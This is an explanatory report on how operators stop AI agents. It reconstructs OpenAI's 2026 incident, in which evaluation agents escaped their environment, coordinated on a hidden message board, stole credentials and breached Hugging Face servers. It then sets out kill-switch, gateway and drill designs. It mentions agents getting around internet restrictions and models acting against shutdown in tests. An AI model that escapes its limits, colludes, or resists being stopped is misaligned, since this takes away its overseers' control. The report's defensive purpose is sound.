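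This was close to a lockdown of the store, and it was a reasonable choice given the evidence. The weak point was how OpenAI lifted it. A rebuilt store was running less than six hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI had closed the known route to administrator access and removed the shared credentials, and it resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the open internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

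OpenAI had repaired the store, but the agents still had the same reasons to misuse it. It was as if the purchasing agent's company had changed the bank password and restarted the agent with the forged invoice still in its inbox. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July didn't know about it or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

Another clue came on 6 July, before the restart, when the rebuilt store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. So few attempts would be easy to miss in a large research network, but they suggested that something was still trying to get out.

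Under a graduated scheme, the runs would have restarted only after the agents' behaviour had been explained, and then only a few at a time. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but wasn't using them on these evaluations. Turning them on would have been the mildest restriction available.

The later investigation also suggests two easy throttles. Agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked on a task, so OpenAI could have capped their effort. It could also have left out the 198 of the 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. This would have removed much of the agents' motive to cheat, but made the test somewhat less able to detect progress on the hardest problems. OpenAI found both patterns only afterwards, though it could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand.

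### 11 to 13 July: the breach, and what Hugging Face did

Between the restart and 19 July, no alarm led OpenAI to stop anything. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

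Hugging Face detected the intrusion, investigated it, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company also went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of an unusually automated attack.

Hugging Face could cut off access to its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents. Only OpenAI could, and it didn't yet know the agents were its own. The intrusion ended six days before OpenAI's next alarm, so OpenAI's later stop can't have ended it. Hugging Face's measures may have ended it, or the agents' runs may have finished.

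On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. This was another chance for OpenAI to check whether its own activity was involved. The public account alone was weak evidence against OpenAI, since many attackers use automation. But OpenAI also knew that its own hacking tests had been running on 5 July, when it found that someone had taken over its package store. Together, these facts would have justified monitoring the tests more closely, though probably not stopping them entirely.

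The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), who reconstructed the timeline from a conference talk by OpenAI, notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days before legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

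### 19 to 29 July: stopping the runs, then the model

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool reported unusual use of the package store's credentials. Responders started stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day, according to OpenAI's detailed timeline, although its summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July. In the five and a half hours in between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

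Under OpenAI's current rule, staff paged at 12:03 would have had until 12:33 to show that the alarm was false or pause the activity, about two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. But the responders linked the alarm to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. A graduated scheme would have given them a first step that didn't require this knowledge, such as freezing the suspicious credentials. If the misuse had continued, they could have suspended all cybersecurity tests while they looked for the source.

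The response escalated quickly once it began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off outgoing network access for everything in that research environment.

Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its family of models and locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down too. Any emergency mode therefore has to include a current list of running models, because a company can't stop a copy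 it doesn't know is running.

All three alarms went off on a weekend. The 19 July alarm came at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not blame staffing, and on-call teams work weekends, but the timing is a good argument for having first steps that software can take without waiting for a person.

### The pause in training

OpenAI also restricted work that had no direct part in the breach. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a limited, more secure way to run code and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, starting with safety research.

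The second measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold afterwards while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It was more careful in lifting these restrictions than it had been on 7 July, because it required evidence about the models as well as repairs to the infrastructure.

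OpenAI paused partly because of the breach and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns.

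### The new procedures

OpenAI's August documents mix rules already in use with plans. The table separates them.

| Procedure | Terms | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Staff receive an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring brings concerning activity to light | In use, as a goal |
| Duty to pause | For the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In force |
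| Unanswered alerts | Software ends the evaluation if the people paged do not respond within "a short period of time" | Planned |
| Severity-based triggers | A framework defines which behaviours staff must escalate and the response to each level of severity | Planned |
| Halting by type | Responders can stop all work of a given type, or all work that uses a given kind of agent or evaluation | Planned, with tools in development |
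| Decision rights | A protocol sets out who decides to pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration | Planned |
| Autonomous shutdown | Software handles the whole shutdown for severe issues | Long-term aim |

The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work. In August, however, the rule required people to act, and the work continued until someone did.

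The two limits add up to an hour, plus the time the monitors take to detect a problem. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 11 hours to get from the first leak at Hugging Face to running their own commands on its servers. The same response time would be far too slow for a fault like Knight Capital's.

The duty to pause means staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. But the responders that day had correctly traced the alarm to a known test, so the new rule's wording might have let them call it a false positive. It would be safer to ask whether the agents had permission to do what they did.

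The monitoring also takes considerable computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI said in August that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October it gave more precise timing from a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to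 interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services.

This is OpenAI's reconstruction of its own incident, and no outside group has published a check of it. OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, and during the investigation it used hindsight to make a monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, the test was easier than a new incident would be. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary week.

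It is also unclear where the replay starts. In OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the open internet about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, so the "first escape" seems to refer to a later event.

The estimate still supports the conclusion that monitors would probably have noticed behaviour this blatant if OpenAI had been running them. It can't show that anyone would have stopped the agents. People received an alarm two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

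### A real test in September

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face incident would have qualified for the framework's "Large Investigation" track, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations.

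Four days later, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay that the monitors work, because nobody had prepared them for this incident.

The response was much worse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most severe alerts.

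An automatic stop that fails silently may be worse than none, because staff can assume that a run is safe if it hasn't been stopped. A system should therefore report to responders whether it tried to stop a run and whether it succeeded. This alarm also came on a Sunday.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. The pause was broad given how little damage the agent had done, but other runs also relied on the network control with the gap. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

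On 29 September, during this second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for developers. They recommend a high-priority alert that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to agents already at work inside a company or for its customers.

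### From a duty to pause to an automatic stop

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that it already covers OpenAI's research infrastructure and that customer-facing systems have separate controls for taking models down.

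Control Room delivers much of what OpenAI planned in August for halting work quickly. It also moves partway towards autonomous shutdown. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitoring system can itself order a stop, depending on how severe the problem is. That matters more than stopping an experiment within 35 seconds, because in June and September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

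OpenAI hasn't released figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Those figures would help show whether OpenAI has set a sensible threshold for automatic stops. If false stops are frequent, researchers will press for a higher threshold, and the response to the next real alarm may again depend on whoever is on call.

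## How a stop order reaches a running agent

OpenAI's Control Room works quickly because all the research jobs it covers get their model output through the same checkpoint. The company with the purchasing agent has no such checkpoint. It gets its AI model, email and banking from three different suppliers, so an order to stop the agent may have to reach several places. The order takes effect only at an enforcement point, which is a place where software or hardware blocks the agent's next step.

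Some AI models have acted against being shut down in tests, so the control must sit outside the agent.

### Where an operator can stop an agent

| Enforcement point | What a stop there ends | What it leaves running | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | New decisions | Scripts already under way, valid credentials | The model company, or an operator that runs its own model |
| Agent software | The agent's main process | Sub-agents, queued jobs, valid credentials | The operator |
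| Tool gateway | Every action that passes through it | The agent's reasoning, and actions by other routes | The operator |
| Credentials | New logins | Sessions that are already open | The operator, or the bank or other service that issued them |
| Network | Connections to and from the agent's machine | Work on the machine itself, and copies elsewhere | The operator or its cloud provider |
| Virtual machine or chip | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines, and jobs that outside services hold | The operator, or whoever owns the hardware |

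A stop order at the model service cuts the agent off from the model that makes its decisions. Control Room does this with job IDs, as Raj explains. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an ID. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a termination order, the engine refuses all requests from that job. OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code is scattered across many projects and changes often, whereas all model requests go through a few uniform engines.

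The job's own program may keep running without the model, as CIOL notes. This is harmless if the program is only waiting for its next instruction. But if the purchasing agent's last output was a script that pays 300 invoices one after another, the script can still finish.

Shutting down the agent's software is the most obvious way to stop it, but it isn't very reliable. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes checks inside the agent's program as the most common approach and structurally the weakest, because a fault in the agent can also break the check. The same team usually maintains the agent and the check, under the same deadlines.

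Oswal and Cadeddu, of the company Aurite AI, built a gateway that decides whether to allow each action an agent requests. To send an email, for example, an agent must first request permission. The gateway checks company rules and the state of the kill switch in the same step, so a stop blocks the agent's next action even if its credentials are still valid. The check must be fast because every action waits for it. The system runs in a few private pilots, and the paper reports no measured results.

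A gateway can stop only the actions that pass through it. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent has no network route to the software that manages the servers, and the tools behind the gateway hold the credentials needed to make changes. Revoking the agent's identity therefore stops it from changing anything, even if its program keeps running.

Revoking an agent's credentials blocks it at the bank or the email provider, but some services check credentials only when a session begins, so an agent with an open session may keep working. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Delinea, which found that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session. Someone also has to disable the agent's key at each outside service. IT Brew's *How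 to decommission an AI agent* relays a recommendation to give every agent its own key. If 21 agents share one key to a payment service, revoking it blocks all of them from that service.

An agent that never holds a credential can't keep using it after a stop order. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests a proxy could add the credential to each outgoing request. The company would stop the agent by switching off that step.

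Blocking the network keeps a running script from reaching anything outside its machine. If the agent's model runs elsewhere, the block also stops the agent from making decisions, because it can no longer reach the model. Switching off the virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, stops everything running on it but erases whatever was in its memory.

The lowest level at which a stop order could be enforced is the chips themselves. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants real-time kill switches in groups of AI chips because safety software currently assumes that the hardware beneath it is secure. An agent would find such a switch hard to get around. But the same chips often serve many customers at once, so shutting them down would interrupt people whose agents are working properly.

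### What outlives the main process

Suppose the operator ends the purchasing agent's main process at 2 p.m. Earlier that day, the agent started two sub-agents to chase late deliveries, scheduled a batch of bank payments for 5 p.m., obtained a bank token valid until midnight, and emailed a supplier to order €30,000 of parts.

The sub-agents will keep emailing suppliers because they are separate programs, possibly on other machines. The bank will make the scheduled payments because it already has the instructions. Anyone who gets the token can use it for another ten hours. The supplier will ship the parts unless somebody cancels the order, which means undoing work rather than stopping it.

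The operator would do better to start with whatever can do the most damage. For an agent that makes payments, the operator could revoke its access token and cancel any payment batch already at the bank, then cut off the sub-agents, and end the main process last. If the main process holds the only list of its sub-agents, ending it first makes them harder to find. The operator should therefore keep a record, outside the agent, of every program the agent starts and every job it schedules.

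Leftover access seems to be common. In the Delinea survey, 42 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that companies had abandoned, discontinued or indefinitely paused 31 per cent of their agent pilots, and that many of these had real credentials that nobody removed. Nobody is likely to be watching those accounts if an attacker starts using them.

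### How many actions fit into the delay

The delay between a fault and the end of its effects has four parts: the time to detect the fault, to decide on a stop, to deliver the order to an enforcement point, and to finish work in progress. If N agents each take r actions per second, then:

actions before everything stops = N × r × (detect + decide + deliver + finish)

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites METR findings that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 agents each acted once every ten seconds, an invented rate, they would together take 70 actions a second, or 126,000 in 30 minutes. The table divides the 30 minutes between the four parts, also using invented figures.

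| Part of the delay | Time | Actions | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | 21,000 | Monitors that check actions as they happen |
| Decide | 20 minutes | 84,000 | Rules that let software order a stop |
| Deliver | 4 minutes | 16,800 | A central check before each action or each model output |
| Finish | 1 minute | 4,200 | Short tasks, and a fresh check on each step of a long one |

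Cutting delivery from four minutes to Control Room's 35 seconds would reduce the total from 126,000 actions to about 112,000. Cutting the decision from 20 minutes to one instead would reduce it to 46,200. OpenAI's rule limits the decision to 30 minutes, but at this rate that time alone would allow 126,000 actions.

OpenAI also describes a monitor for long-running sessions that cuts the time needed to decide on a stop much further. It tracks the agent's work over the whole session, and when it finds signs that the agent is getting around a limit, it can itself pause the session and alert the user. A false alarm only delays the work until the user checks it and resumes the session.

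A milder restriction can do nearly as well without stopping any agents. The 700 agents take 21,000 actions before the alarm. If software throttles them all to a tenth of their usual rate as soon as it goes off, they take another 10,500 in the remaining 25 minutes. The total is 31,500, a quarter of the original figure, even though people take just as long to decide and the order takes just as long to arrive.

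The formula assumes a constant number of agents. If the agents create sub-agents and their number doubles every ten minutes, they take about 424,000 actions in the half hour, more than three times the total for a constant number. In that case, blocking the creation of new agents should be one of the first steps.

Most of these actions might be harmless, and a single bad one might do all the damage, but the calculation is still a useful check on a plan. If agents act 70 times a second and an operator expects to contain a fault after 100 actions, the operator has less than a second and a half for all four parts.

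### When the control system itself breaks

An operator can let an agent run until it receives a stop order, or let it run only while it holds a short-lived permission that it must keep renewing. If the control system fails and can't send orders or renew permissions, an agent that waits for a stop order keeps running, while one that needs renewal stops when its permission expires.

An agent controlled by stop orders keeps working until it receives one, so nobody can stop it by that route if the control server crashes or the order gets lost on the network. This design suits an agent that would do more harm by stopping suddenly than by running with a fault.

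An agent with a renewable permission must stop if the permission isn't renewed. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the agent requests a new one every 30. To stop an agent, the operator refuses to renew its permission. If the control server crashes, the permissions run out and every agent stops within a minute. The gateway has to enforce the expiry, because a faulty agent might ignore it.

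The length of the permission is a compromise. A 60-second permission lets agents keep working through a server failure of up to 30 seconds, but the 700 agents could take as many as 4,200 actions after the operator decides not to renew it. A six-second permission would cut that maximum to 420, but the server would have to handle about 233 renewals a second instead of 23, and a failure of just over three seconds would begin to halt healthy agents.

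Control Room's 35-second delay comes from a similar compromise. Its engines handle so many requests that they reuse recent approvals for a short time, so a job can keep running after someone orders it to stop. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

Stored approvals are more dangerous the longer they last. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a fictional company whose customer support agent relies on approvals granted when it started. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then use the agent's account-management powers, because nothing checks individual requests. A stop order would fail in the same way if the tools kept accepting old approvals.

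If Control Room fails, it denies all requests for model output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in November this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also continually checks for models running outside the system, which Control Room could not stop by denying requests.

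Oswal and Cadeddu also designed their gateway to fail closed, and they acknowledge that when it goes down, every agent behind it stops. The gateway therefore has to be as dependable as the most critical agent that uses it. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile because controls that fail open stop protecting a company when something goes wrong.

An operator can reduce the trade-off by giving each of the agent's powers a separate permission with its own time limit. The purchasing agent's permission to pay could last ten seconds, its permission to send email five minutes, and its permission to read invoices a day. If the control system failed, the agent would lose the power to pay within ten seconds but could still prepare payments for a person to make. A short failure would put the agent in a restricted mode rather than stop it completely.

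Expiring credentials are a slower version of the same idea. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". A credential that lasts eight hours is no use in an emergency, but it limits how long a forgotten agent can keep working.

A control can also break without anyone noticing. While Oswal and Cadeddu were building their system, a component meant to verify records of the agents' actions verified nothing for fifty days but kept reporting that it was ready. It reported this when there were no errors, and a disconnected component produces none. They also found a set of alerts that nothing was evaluating.

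A company can check that the control has worked recently by testing it on a regular schedule. For example, it could create a dummy agent, revoke its permission to make payments, and have it try every hour to pay one cent to the company's own account. If the payment goes through, or if the refusal doesn't appear in the log, staff know that the stop is broken before they need it.

### Stops that survive a restart

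Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, normally replaces any copy of a program that ends, so to stop an agent the operator has to set its number of copies to zero. Some companies also use a tool that keeps such settings matched to a stored file. That tool may change the zero back to one, in which case the operator also has to edit the file.

A stop order must also cover the same agent under a new name. Control Room records a stopped job as terminated, so the job can't resume under its old ID. But if a researcher started the same experiment again, it would get a new ID, and a block on the old ID alone would not cover it. For the purchasing agent, the company could bar its accounts and configuration as well as its current process.

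The record of the stop should be on a different machine from the agent, and the gateway should read it before allowing the agent's first action. If the gateway can't find or read the record, the safer default is to treat the agent as stopped.

### Attacks on the breaker

An attacker may want to trip a breaker or to keep it from tripping. An attacker could disrupt the company's business by sending the purchasing agent a flood of strange invoices until its breaker cuts off payments. If the agent runs on renewable permissions, overloading the permission server would also stop it, along with every other agent that depends on that server. Anyone who can forge a stop order can also shut down the company's agents.

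The company can separate the permission server's traffic from the agents' ordinary traffic, accept stop orders only from verified accounts, and limit what any one signal can trigger. If odd invoices can at most put the agent into a mode where a person approves payments, an attacker gains much less by sending them.

An attacker who controls an agent would want to disable the breaker, and so might an agent that treats the breaker as an obstacle to its task. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, as OpenAI's agents did with the shared package store. A kill switch on a server that agents can administer would offer little protection.

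*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that the software managing the servers reject any attempt by an agent's account to change programs in the areas that hold the agents and the cluster's control software. This rule works even if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway, because the management software checks every change itself. The paper also recommends that a separate team control the link between an agent's account and its cloud permissions, since an agent that could edit this link might give itself more access.

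An agent can fill up the log of refused actions if every refusal adds a line to the database. When a person's request fails, they usually read the error and stop, but an agent may retry thousands of times. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep one line for each type of unknown action and update it on every attempt. They also make sure that a failure in this log can't change the gateway's decision.

A company's own control software may include agents, for example to deliver logs to customers. Oswal and Cadeddu route these agents through the same gateway as all other agents and subject them to the same kill switch. Otherwise, an attacker who took over one of them would have privileged access that the kill switch couldn't revoke.

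### Commercial switches and official advice

Several security companies began selling kill switches for agents in the second half of 2026, and the switches act at different enforcement points. According to Cybernews, CrowdStrike says its switch ends an agent where it is running, blocks it from restarting and cuts its access to the corporate network. Those measures would not stop a payment that a bank has already scheduled.

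JetStream Security's switch works mainly through access rights. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), the company says it can shut down one agent while leaving the others running, and reverse the shutdown later. Shutting down a single agent this way requires every agent to have its own access rights, which many companies have not yet set up.

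In *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), Straiker promises to take coding agents and customer-built agents offline "in seconds" once a member of the security team decides to do so. The promise covers only the time after that decision, so the customer's staff still have to decide quickly. On 28 September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries.

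All of these are the sellers' own claims. Before relying on one, a buyer should find out how long a stop takes with hundreds of agents running, how often it failed in tests, and whether it reaches sub-agents and agents that other companies host.

The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and plans to replace it with formal guidance. The agency says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the AI process may not be enough, so the agency also recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and its model.

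Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions but leaves a script running. Restricting the network as well keeps the script from reaching the bank. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and credentials with the shortest workable life, both of which make a stop faster and more selective. It suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first and extending this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective, which seems sensible given OpenAI's weekend alarms.

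### How many firms can stop an agent within an hour

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. The company, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK. Only 6 per cent could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, but 58 per cent had already needed to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. So at least 52 per cent had faced such an incident and still couldn't revoke access within an hour.

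Other surveys found much higher figures. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives in six countries. It found that 26 per cent could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55 per cent within hours, while 5 per cent couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all. In Cequence Security's survey, 32 per cent could automatically detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes, and 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps.

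ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Thirty-two per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, 7 per cent said it would take longer, and 56 per cent didn't know.

These surveys asked different people different questions, which may explain part of the gap between 6 and 32 per cent. Halting a system can be as simple as switching off a server, whereas revoking an agent's access may involve a dozen suppliers. Gravitee, Okta and Cequence sell products in this area and benefit from alarming results. ISACA's 56 per cent may be the most believable figure, because people who have never tried to stop an agent can only guess how long it would take. The confident answers in all four surveys probably include many such guesses.

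One likely cause of slow responses is that many agents don't have their own identity. Gravitee found that only 17 per cent of organisations give each agent one, and in Okta's survey 21 per cent govern agents through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. To stop one agent, such a company first has to work out which credentials or accounts it uses, and may then have to cut off other agents that share them.

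### Stand-down drills

Operators can run a stand-down drill to check whether a stop order works, rather than guess. Homeland Security News Wire defines the drill as a test that an agent, once told to stand down, can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. It argues that organisations must test agents as a team. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing them one at a time would not have shown what they could do together.

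The company with the purchasing agent could hold a drill with a test bank account. Staff would let the agent start its sub-agents, open a session with the bank and schedule a payment for the evening. They would then order a stop and note when each enforcement point first refused a request. After that, they would try the old token from another computer and restart the server to see whether the agent came back. In the evening they would check whether the payment had gone through. On another day they would switch off the control system without ordering a stop, to see whether the agents stopped.

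Homeland Security News Wire also advises organisations to give agents no access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. But obedience in a drill is weak evidence that an agent will obey in a real incident. A harder drill replaces the agent with a simple program that ignores the order and keeps trying to make payments. If every payment is blocked, the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

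A passed drill proves that an order reached the agents on the company's list, on that day and with that configuration. It doesn't test detection or the decision to stop, because staff chose the moment, and it can't reveal an agent that is missing from the list. Even 20 successful drills out of 20 are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true delivery failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The company should repeat the drill whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool may open a route that bypasses the gateway.

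## What stopping breaks, and how to stop safely

A successful stop order can itself do damage because it halts the agent at whatever point it has reached in its work. Some work is left half finished, and services that relied on the agent have to run without it. A broad stop also cuts off people who had nothing to do with the fault.

### An order that nobody recorded

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 valves for €12,000 through a supplier's website. Someone stops it just after the supplier accepts, before it can enter the order in the company's accounts and tell the warehouse. The company now owes €12,000 that its books don't show, and the warehouse may turn the delivery away. If the agent restarts, sees that valves are running low and finds no order in the accounts, it will probably order 400 more.

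Within a single database, programmers prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all. The supplier and the company have separate databases, so the company's software can't simply reverse the supplier's half. A stop order can also end up half finished, because it has to reach several separate systems. Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, calls the stop button a "distributed transaction".

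The usual remedy is a log of pending steps, stored outside the agent. Before the agent sends an order, the gateway gives the order a number and writes "sending" in the log. The gateway changes the entry to "accepted" when the supplier confirms and to "recorded" once the order is in the accounts. The steps staff must take after a stop depend on when the stop came.

| Moment of the stop | Log entry | Does the order exist? | Repair |
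|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gateway writes the entry | None | No | None |
| After the entry, before the order goes out | Sending | No | Close the entry, or send the order |
| After the supplier accepts, before the log changes | Sending | Yes | Record the order or cancel it |
| After the log changes, before the accounts do | Accepted | Yes | Record the order or cancel it |
| After the order is in the accounts | Recorded | Yes | Tell the warehouse, if the agent hadn't |

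The log entry is the same in the second and third rows, so staff have to ask the supplier whether it has an order with that number. The number also makes retrying safer if the supplier's system treats a second request with the same number as a repeat rather than a new order.

Cancelling the valve order would be a compensating action, one that offsets an earlier action. Compensating actions rarely restore things exactly. The supplier may charge a fee, and an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. It therefore helps to do the easily reversed steps first, such as reserving the budget, and place the order only when everything else is ready.

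A suspect agent shouldn't carry out its own repairs, so the company needs a separate recovery account for a person or a simple program. Otherwise, if the operator revokes the only credentials that can cancel an order, nobody can cancel it. NHIMG, a publisher on the security of software identities, similarly recommends storing the state of the work separately from the authority to act on it.

Checkpoints limit how much work a stop can lose. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent's state, saved when nothing is half done. If the agent saves one after every invoice, a stop interrupts at most one invoice. The operator can also let the agent continue to its next checkpoint, which avoids leaving an invoice half finished but gives a fault more time to do damage. If an invoice takes two minutes, the wait averages one minute, so a fault that costs €60,000 an hour would cost another €1,000 on average.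 *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests both a hard stop and a graceful pause of this kind, and recommends a way to roll back as well.

If staff roll back to the checkpoint from just before the valve order, the agent has no memory of the order and may place it again, so they have to compare the checkpoint with the log first. Gulf News says that halting further changes to customer records doesn't correct the changes already made, and that restarting before someone has checked them could let the problem continue.

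### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine designers have a similar problem, because a heavy machine keeps moving for a time after its power goes off. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

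Cutting the power can be a slow or dangerous way to stop a machine. A large saw blade can coast for a minute or more without power, whereas a motor that brakes it may stop it in seconds. An electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it was lifting. For an emergency stop, the standard permits category 0 or category 1 but not category 2, because category 2 leaves the power on and the machine could start moving again.

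| Category | Equivalent for an agent | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block every action and revoke credentials immediately | Money is going to a fraudster | Orders that nobody recorded |
| 1 | Finish or cancel the current step, update the log, then revoke credentials | The agent is wasteful or confused, but not hostile | A faulty agent uses the extra time |
| 2 | Pause at a checkpoint with credentials still valid | A person needs to check something odd | The agent starts again by mistake |

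A category 1 stop needs a time limit that doesn't depend on the part being stopped. Machine builders often use a separate timer that cuts the power even if the motor has failed to slow down. The purchasing agent's gateway could similarly give the agent 60 seconds and then revoke its credentials, whatever the agent is doing. During that minute, the gateway should accept only the steps needed to finish or cancel the current order, so that a faulty agent can't use the time to make other payments.

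Cutting grid power to a data centre may not achieve a category 0 stop. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. An authority that cut the grid supply might black out the surrounding streets without stopping the AI system.

### When an abrupt stop causes the accident

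*The Law of Stop* compares an escalator, which has a simple stop button, with a process plant, which needs a sequenced shutdown. It points out that a needless stop can injure riders even on an escalator. In a process plant, doing the shutdown steps in the wrong order can cause an explosion.

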